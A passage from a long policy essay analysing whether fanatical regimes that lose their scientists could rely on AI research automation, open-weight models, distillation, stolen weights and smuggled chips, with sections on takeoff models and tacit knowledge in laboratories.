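Those numbers depend heavily on the assumption that a task is hard for AI only because it is long. METR's tasks are software and research problems on which it could time people. Deciding which problem deserves a year's work, or whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake, may be hard for some other reason, and the best scientists are unusually good at both. If these judgments stayed hard for AI for years, the human-only share would stop falling while it was still well above 1%, and the regime would remain in the upper rows of the table.

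The elasticity of 0.61 is also a weak point, because nobody has measured it for AI research. Tadepalli takes it from a model of automation across the whole economy and allows a range from 0 to 0.83. Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run the AI researchers but not those that test ideas, so in this respect it is more optimistic about machines than Whitfill and Wu's formula.

### Better methods or more chips

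If regimes come to depend on compute instead of talent, it matters how much of AI progress comes from compute. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders' estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

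Anthropic needs less compute for the final training run than outsiders thought, but it finds the methods that make this possible by running experiments, which take a great many chips. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and OpenAI is estimated to have spent 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments. A regime short of chips would therefore gain little from smaller training runs if it had to discover everything itself, but it would need much less compute if it could copy the methods.

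Estimates of how fast the methods improve vary widely, and Cunningham and colleagues list several. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level in the text-prediction stage of training falls to a third of its previous amount each year. In 2026 Ho estimated that, for the whole development process, it falls to a tenth. A regime whose algorithms were a tenth as efficient as its rival's would be about two years behind at the first rate and one year behind at the second, though each month of the shorter lag would cover more progress.

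Copied methods are also less useful to a regime with few chips, because many of them help only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique saves almost nothing in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency in early training had improved by 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of the leading models. Davidson thinks the effect does little to hold back the leading companies, which probably measure their progress every few months at roughly the scale they are using. But a regime with a hundredth of their compute would be using methods chosen for much bigger machines.

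Some of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using every combination of the published designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient over that period, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. Still, neither Whitfill and Wu's formula nor Tadepalli's has a term for data. A regime can download public collections as easily as anyone else, but not private ones.

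### Whether research could speed itself up

So far the regime's lag has been steady. It would do more harm if AI research began to accelerate on its own, with better AI finding better algorithms that improve the AI further, without more people or chips. A rival that reached that point a few months earlier could gain more in those months than it used to gain in years.

Whitfill and Wu work out when progress could take off. If σ is above 1, it does so when φ + λ is greater than 1, meaning that the gains from extra AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. At σ = 1 the condition is stricter, because only labour's share of the effort grows. If σ is below 1, fixed research compute eventually puts a ceiling on effort, and takeoff would need φ above 1. In that case human researchers alone would already have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.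 At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, no number of AI researchers could raise effort above twice the amount of compute.

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. On their figures, the acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Between early 2025 and mid-2026 Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers came to estimate that AI made them four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated. So in September 2026 they judged the feedback too weak to sustain itself, but growing.

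Tadepalli's results are more evenly split. In Tadepalli's model, acceleration requires AI to take over tasks fast enough and to become efficient enough at the tasks it has. The central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, where 2 would be just enough. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, 49% of the draws produced self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the input ranges are wide and the data describe the past. The pace of efficiency gains accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs together.

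Losing scientists harms a fanatical regime most if AI can accelerate research but some tasks still require humans. A rival with ten times as many able people would get through those last tasks sooner and take off first. Purging scientists would do the regime much less harm if no human-only tasks remained or if acceleration never came.

### How much of the work AI does already

All of this depends on how far automation has got, and the evidence comes almost entirely from a few American companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains in writing code. It also notes that most benchmarks test software engineering, that few test how well AI chooses ideas, and that a good benchmark score does not show how much faster a real team works.

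Companies have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the compute goes. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated each. It publishes only the totals, so outsiders cannot see which tasks people still do, which is the information that would be most useful to a regime deciding which researchers it could do without.

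The closest look by outsiders is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

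The doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a best estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate was 1.4.

Other writers accept the speed-up but dispute the cause. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) points out that a company will want to give its researchers more chips as they become more productive. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, making researchers four times as productive makes progress only 2.1 times as fast if compute stays fixed. Once Tadepalli counts the extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration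 drops below half. By the same formula, a regime that had the same people and AI as a rival, but a tenth of its research compute, would progress at about 35% of the rival's pace.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), is more sceptical. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that jump to AI doing research, because AI was not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* confirms the earlier acceleration, of about 90% from April 2024, and links it to reasoning models. METR's staff saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which counts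 in METR's favour, but nobody outside the two organisations can check it.

METR also reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is some evidence against an elasticity near zero, but not strong evidence, because according to Tadepalli, Anthropic was probably adding compute at the same time, and a chip shortage would show only if Anthropic stopped adding it.

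Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the findings to revise its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. They now expect what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, the group member with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

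An AI company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A regime with such a system would no longer be absolutely dependent on free-thinking scientists for AI research. But this definition compares AI alone with people alone, and a company could meet it while its best researchers still made its AI considerably more productive. A regime without such researchers could therefore still be at a disadvantage against rivals, which will have both.

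## Where a regime would get the chips and the models

Most of the comparisons so far were between a regime and a rival with the same AI. In practice a regime would have to train an AI researcher itself, download one, imitate one by collecting its answers, or steal one. In each case it would also need chips to run copies of the AI.

### Training a model at home

A regime that trains its own model doesn't depend on a foreign AI company and decides for itself what the model learns. The nearest real cases are Chinese AI companies, which have able staff but far fewer chips than their American competitors. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho asks whether such companies can make up for the shortage by using their compute better.

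A regime with few chips could try to invent better methods. Scarcity helps a little, because a company with few chips has more reason to try a risky method that might save compute. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match, although the o1 figure is a guess. But companies with more chips can run more experiments, and they also pay better. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho thinks the companies with the most compute probably innovate faster, and points out that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important methods.

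A regime could also copy other people's methods. Researchers gossip, change jobs and work out rivals' methods from public hints. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. However, the rich companies copy too, and a company that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. Copiers evidently still need to run experiments, since MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

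A fanatical regime would do worse than these companies at both, because it has driven out or cut off many of the able researchers with foreign contacts who invent methods, pick up gossip and reconstruct a rival's work. Until AI can do that work, the regime is short of both chips and people.

### Downloading an open-weight model

The cheapest way for a regime to get an AI researcher is to download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. Most of the leading ones come from China. The download is free, and nobody can take it back. The regime also gets the finished work of the scientists who built the model, including their judgement about which methods to keep, without being able to make those decisions itself.

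Closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the parameters secret, are better than open ones. Researchers usually measure the lag by checking how long ago a closed model first reached an open model's test score. Epoch AI did this with its Capabilities Index in May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists earlier and later results. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, made its own estimate for one Chinese model. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the most recent figure.

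| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | about 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking and computer security | 6 to 7 months |
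| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes 17 tests and helps explain the spread. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. New research problems are more like the private tests, so a regime that wants a model to do research would probably face one of the longer lags.

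Even so, the lag is short compared with the decades that German science departments stayed weak. Lifland and colleagues forecast that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will arrive in 2027. If that proved right and the lag stayed under a year, a regime could download something similar by 2028.

But the regime would depend on companies continuing to release their best models openly, and they may stop. Ho reports that Alibaba has shown signs of preferring closed releases and that Meta has wavered on open ones. If the Chinese companies stopped, a regime would have to fall back on American open-weight models, and the best of those, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind in December by Raschka's measure.

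### Learning from a better model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's abilities with much less compute than it would take to develop them from scratch.

Ho considers distillation the best hope for a company short of chips, because it helps followers more than leaders. The evidence for how much it helps is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of the method, so sixfold is an upper limit on what it contributed. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho guesses, with low confidence,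 that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective. If it were four times more effective, a tenfold gap in compute would act like a 2.5-fold gap.

Size sets one limit. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, and their scores fell as they shrank.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard school mathematics competition) | MATH (competition-style problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) |
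|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests, so a developer who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate distillation. Distilled models also tend to know fewer facts. To reason well over long tasks, a model usually also needs to learn by trial and error, which takes chips and many practice problems.

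Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, which its owner can refuse. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, the alleged total was at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. More than 28 million went to operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba, and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP stresses that these are Anthropic's own allegations, and that test scores cannot show how much of China's progress came from distillation rather than good engineering.

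By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their defences against distillation, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists this among the reasons for delays to Chinese models, including Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5. Companies with thousands of engineers are struggling to get around these defences, and a small, heavily sanctioned state would probably find it harder. Such a state could instead distil from an open-weight model on its own chips, where nobody could block it, but it would gain only the capabilities the open model already had.

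### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only one of these methods that could give a regime a closed model itself. On the day of the theft, the regime would have no lag behind its rival, and it would have the results of the rival's best scientists without having employed any of them. AI companies guard the model files closely, so stealing them takes a capable intelligence service, which some fanatical states have.

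A stolen model falls behind because the regime's copy stays the same while the company it came from keeps improving its own. The same happened to Kimi K3.1 Pro, though nobody stole it. It was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot AI released its parameters on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because it had not changed in those 29 days. A regime that stole the world's best model and could not improve it would be about a year behind after a year.

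A stolen AI model loses value each time a rival builds a better one, whereas an atomic bomb built from a stolen 1945 design would still deter an invasion today. A regime that only wants to run its own laboratories and weapons programmes can manage with an old model, but one that wants to keep up with its rivals has to keep stealing newer models or improve the stolen one on its own.

If the stolen model were a good AI researcher, the regime could use copies of it to develop better models. The theft would therefore be most valuable when AI became able to replace researchers, which is also when companies would have most reason to guard their models. Even then, a regime with a tenth of its rival's compute would have only about a tenth of its rival's research effort, as in the worked example on compute.

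### Models that the labs keep back

Measurements of the lag compare only models that the public can use, so they leave out any that a company is still testing or has decided not to sell. Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), access to the model helped the makers of Firefox fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as they had averaged in 2025. A regime could not download the model or openly buy access to it, and the restricted release also made it much harder to distil.

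That summer, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found that Moonshot's newest model still performed significantly below the most recent leading models at hacking.

These abilities matter most to a regime interested in weapons, and companies are most likely to restrict the models that have them. The regime should therefore expect to be furthest behind in the work it most wants AI to do. If companies also began to keep their best automated researchers for their own use, the published lag could stay at four months while the real lag grew.

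### Chips to run the copies

Running a leading model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the commentator scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 billion bytes each. A group that size can answer many requests at once, but a regime that wanted the equivalent of thousands of researchers working all day would need a great many groups, plus more chips to test the researchers' ideas.

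A regime with few chips could use smaller models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Governments would find it very hard to keep gaming graphics cards out of any country. So even a badly isolated regime could have some AI help, though it would lag further behind the best models.

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, which greatly reduces China's supply. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and campaigns for stricter controls, so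 it has a reason to choose figures that show the controls working.

Chinese companies have found two ways round the controls.

- **Smuggling.** American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
- **Renting.** The controls covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad, so Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

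In November 2026 the US government introduced a rule restricting Chinese access to overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the usual gap between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Tencent has delayed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the rule to hurt in the short term but also to give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips quickly.

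These measures would make it harder for a fanatical regime to buy or rent chips, and would slow the release of the Chinese open-weight models it could download. But smuggling matters more for a small state than for a large one. A few thousand smuggled chips would hardly affect China's position, while they could allow a country with almost none to do its first serious AI research.

### Iran, North Korea and Russia

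Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan under the Taliban reveal little about their AI work, and Afghanistan has almost no AI industry. Iran's government presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025 and said the platform would keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. Iranian universities train excellent mathematicians, but many of them leave the country. Maryam Mirzakhani, the first woman to win the Fields Medal, earned her bachelor's degree at Sharif University in Tehran and made her career in the United States.

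North Korea has been more successful at theft than at AI research. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, which is more than half the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. North Korea could therefore probably pay for a large batch of smuggled chips if it found a seller, but it would also have to power them despite chronic electricity shortages. In early 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported that people linked to North Korea were using their chatbots, partly to help North Koreans get remote jobs at foreign companies under false names.

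Althaus and colleagues do not count Russia among the clearly fanatical states, but Russia shows what a bigger economy can do under sanctions after many specialists have left. Its digital minister told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the total, had gone abroad that year. The state-controlled bank Sberbank still trains its own GigaChat models. Another large bank, T-Bank, built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, so it got the results of Chinese research without paying for that research.

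None of these countries is known to have built a model close to the best American or Chinese ones. For now, their most realistic way to get automated researchers is to download a model from a Chinese or American company.

### Whether an early lead would last

A regime that is always a few months behind might not mind much. It would mind if the leader's advantage kept growing until nobody could catch up. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, models how this could happen between two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. The central equation describes the gap in the quality of their AI:

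rate of change of Δx = φ + λΔx + βΔz

- Δx is the gap in quality, on a logarithmic scale.
- φ is the leader's head start, which lasts from 3 to 24 months and then fades.
- Δz is the gap in how widely the two blocs use AI, and β is how much a bloc learns from using it.
- λ determines what the gap does on its own. If λ is negative, knowledge leaks to the follower and the gap shrinks. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader to improve its AI still faster, and the gap grows.

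With λ at −0.15 and no other effects, any gap halves in about 4.6 years. With λ at 0.5, the gap doubles about every 1.4 years. Two more equations add the effects of better AI on how widely it is used and of higher income on spending on chips.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. A longer head start made the extreme outcome more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

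The results depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ, −0.30 to 0.50. Every value in it is equally likely, so about five runs in eight have a positive λ, which means they assume that a lead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. By these proportions, roughly 78% of the runs with a positive λ reached a 100-fold gap, but only about 5% of the others did. The model therefore shows what would follow if AI research became self-reinforcing, but gives little indication of whether it will. The upper limit of 0.50 is itself an educated guess, which assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader.

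So far, Chinese developers seem to have kept up a steady pursuit of American ones. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, every leading model was American and Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Based on figures in SCSP's report, the gap in Epoch's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had overtaken the standard version of a model that had led the field weeks earlier.

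This is good evidence that followers can keep up while AI does only part of the research, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Ho thinks Chinese companies have kept up partly because the gap in compute has stayed roughly constant, and expects that gap to narrow little in the next two or three years. Ho also warns that the leaders can run more copies of better AIs to speed up their own research, which could widen their lead even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues judge that this feedback cannot yet sustain itself, which favours the followers for now.

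Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The most effective policy was to restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and the materials for making them. At medium strength, this prevented the 100-fold gap in 68% of cases where AI progress did not speed up further AI progress, but in only 6% of cases where it did. A state like North Korea could not impose such restrictions on the United States.

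Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, so the leader's advantage in the model doesn't come from having better scientists. If AI research did become self-reinforcing in this way, even a regime that had kept all its scientists would fall behind unless it also had the chips.

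## Skills that are not written down

People who study laboratories have long argued that equipment and documents are not enough, because much of what a good laboratory can do is never written down and scientists learn it by working beside other scientists. If so, a regime that dismisses its experts loses skills that it cannot look up. Downloading or stealing a model and smuggling in chips may not restore them, because a model trained mostly on documents may lack those skills too.

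Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who left Berlin for Manchester in 1933, when the Nazis began dismissing Jewish scientists, and later turned to philosophy. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not explain how. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering along a curve that depends on speed and angle of lean. A physicist can write this rule as a formula, but learning the formula does not stop a beginner from falling off.

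Polanyi saw the same thing in industry. A Hungarian factory imported a machine for blowing light bulbs and could not make one flawless bulb with it for a year, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. Polanyi concluded that such skills pass only by example, from master to apprentice, and that a skill nobody practises for a generation is lost. If so, a regime that expelled its masters would do damage that lasts long after it reversed the policy.

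### Seven laboratories and one laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how the skill of building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure, spread from one laboratory to another. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and somebody who had already built one could make the simplest version in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories they had learned from.

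Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though there was plenty to read and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Even then the first attempt often failed, and the laboratories went back with more questions.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered every question from visitors but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

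The laser's builders did not themselves know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to machine them could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well.

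Collins gives another example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, which would make the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

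*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a slower case. Russian physicists measured how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the result. Collins used the case to sort tacit knowledge into five kinds, which the table lists in plainer words.

| Kind | Why the paper leaves it out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The scientist would rather not tell, or the journal has no room | Laser builders who answered only what visitors asked |
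| Mismatched | The two sides pay attention to different details | The capacitor on the bench |
| Shown | Words and diagrams cannot convey it, but pointing or touching can | How tightly to clamp a wire |
| Unrecognised | The scientist does it without knowing that it matters | A transformer that made one laser work, though its builders thought it unimportant |
| Unconscious | People do it without knowing how, and learn by imitation | Speaking one's own language grammatically |

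The laser failures mostly came from the concealed, mismatched and unrecognised kinds, and in all of these somebody could have written down the missing fact. Collins did not claim that building the laser from documents was impossible. A later article gave scale drawings and even part numbers, though its American readers began by telephoning its authors. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser. So a laboratory without contacts can rediscover what it was never told if it can make enough attempts. This matters for AI, which can make attempts at little expense in some kinds of work.

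### Whether weapons makers could forget

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at Edinburgh, applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 paper in the *American Journal of Sociology*. They argued that designers learn much of their judgement from older designers and from tests. If design work stopped for long enough, nobody would be left to teach the next generation, and the surviving documents would not be enough. The world could "uninvent" the bomb in the limited sense that a state that wanted it again would come closer to reinventing it than to copying it.

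An account in The Independent describes how badly the first designers misjudged the work. Edward Teller remembered that Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, told him to stay away from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos because the design work would be too easy. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

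MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument suggests that a regime that purges its scientists could lose the ability to make new weapons, even if it keeps its files and finished weapons. It is hard to say how serious this risk is. The Soviets did not test a bomb until 1949, even though Fuchs had passed them designs, but they were also short of uranium, so the delay is poor evidence of how much unwritten skill mattered. Fanatical regimes have also usually spared their weapons laboratories, so the skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi worried about is the one such a regime is most likely to keep.

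### The unwritten part of AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, divides AI research into scientists' tasks, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting odd results, and engineers' tasks, such as writing code, finding bugs and keeping experiments from crashing. Both kinds of task involve craft. According to Chan and colleagues, monitoring a large training run takes rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions, and there is little evidence so far on how well AI does it.

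In 2022, Meta trained a model called OPT-175B and released the team's logbook. The run used 992 chips for about two months. Hardware kept failing, and the engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times. At times the model's errors suddenly began to grow instead of shrink, so the engineers went back to a saved copy and resumed training with smaller adjustments. Engineers typically learn from experience when to do this and how far to go back.

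But Meta could publish the logbook because the work had left a record. Nearly everything in a training run happens inside computers, which can store every command, setting and error message, whereas laser builders in 1971 had no such record of where they put the capacitor. The craft of AI research is therefore unusually easy to turn into text, which a model can learn from. Models already do some of the job of an experienced colleague. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of new data scientists who give the company's whole codebase to its coding agent, Claude Code, and have it explain how the parts depend on one another.

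The leading companies keep their logs private, so a regime that stole a model's weights without the logs would have the finished model but no record of the skilled work that produced it.

Toner and colleagues also point to a weakness in the AI systems themselves. People gain tacit knowledge through practice, but a model does not accumulate skill as it works. It has only what it learned in training and what somebody gives it for the current task. Developers partly get around this by having agents keep notes for later sessions, but the agents then again have to write the skill down.

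Agents also miss things that a team takes for granted. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that models struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints, and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. Open-source maintainers write the test's criteria for acceptable work, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. The best model listed, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Unstated constraints are an ordinary form of tacit knowledge, and the test suggests that by October 2026 AI had learned a fair amount of it but still had much less than the maintainers.

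### Two factoring records in 16 days

The clearest recent evidence against the objection comes from code-breaking. RSA encryption relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Cryptographers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers. In 2020 six specialists factored an 829-bit number, a record that stood for six years.

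On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number. Scientific American at first reported that Lu seemed to have used no AI, but Lu's own account, published on 9 September, describes a large role for Devin agents. Lu used the best known factoring method and CADO-NFS, an open-source program for it. The agents helped move the heaviest calculations onto GPUs, the chips also used for AI, tune the program's settings and organise the work. According to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's account, the computation took roughly two weeks and about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000. The longest stage, a search for billions of numbers with a special property, cost about a tenth as much as it had with the best publicly known methods.

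Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists only the two primes. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to GPUs and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) adds that the GPUs were idle. The tracker *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed 896 bits as the public record on 1 December, and it attributes the year's results to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

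Getting the most out of factoring software used to take people who had worked on it for years. Two individuals with coding agents beat them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such skill passes only from master to apprentice. This doesn't show that a regime could do without the masters altogether. CADO-NFS, which anybody can download, already contained much of its developers' skill, and Weis had a doctorate in cryptography from MIT. The agents replaced the specialist labour needed to get from a good program to a record.

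Lawrence, who built a simpler factoring program with OpenAI's agent Codex, found a similar division. Codex was excellent at writing code and spotting mistakes, but it tended not to experiment or analyse unless told to, so someone still had to know which measurements to ask for.

### Rebuilding old games

Recovering the source code of old video games called for a more unusual skill. Companies sold the games as machine code and kept the source code that their programmers wrote. Hobbyists try to recover it by writing code until a compiler, the program that translates source into machine code, produces exactly the machine code in the original game. It helps to know the quirks of a 1990s compiler and to have a feel for how programmers of the time would have written a loop. A single game could take a volunteer team years.

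By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to reverse-engineer video games. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reported that the site decomp.dev was closing, and that the site said this was because AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits AI so well because a computer can compare each attempt with the original game.

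The same is true of factoring, where anyone can check an answer by multiplying the two primes and can time each version of the program. In 1971 the laser builders needed visits because nobody knew which details mattered and each trial took days or weeks. An agent that gets a result within seconds can try thousands of variations and find the details that matter without being told. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) writes that AI projects that used to take a year of engineering and experiments now take weeks or sometimes days, although he is also making a case for university laboratories like his own.

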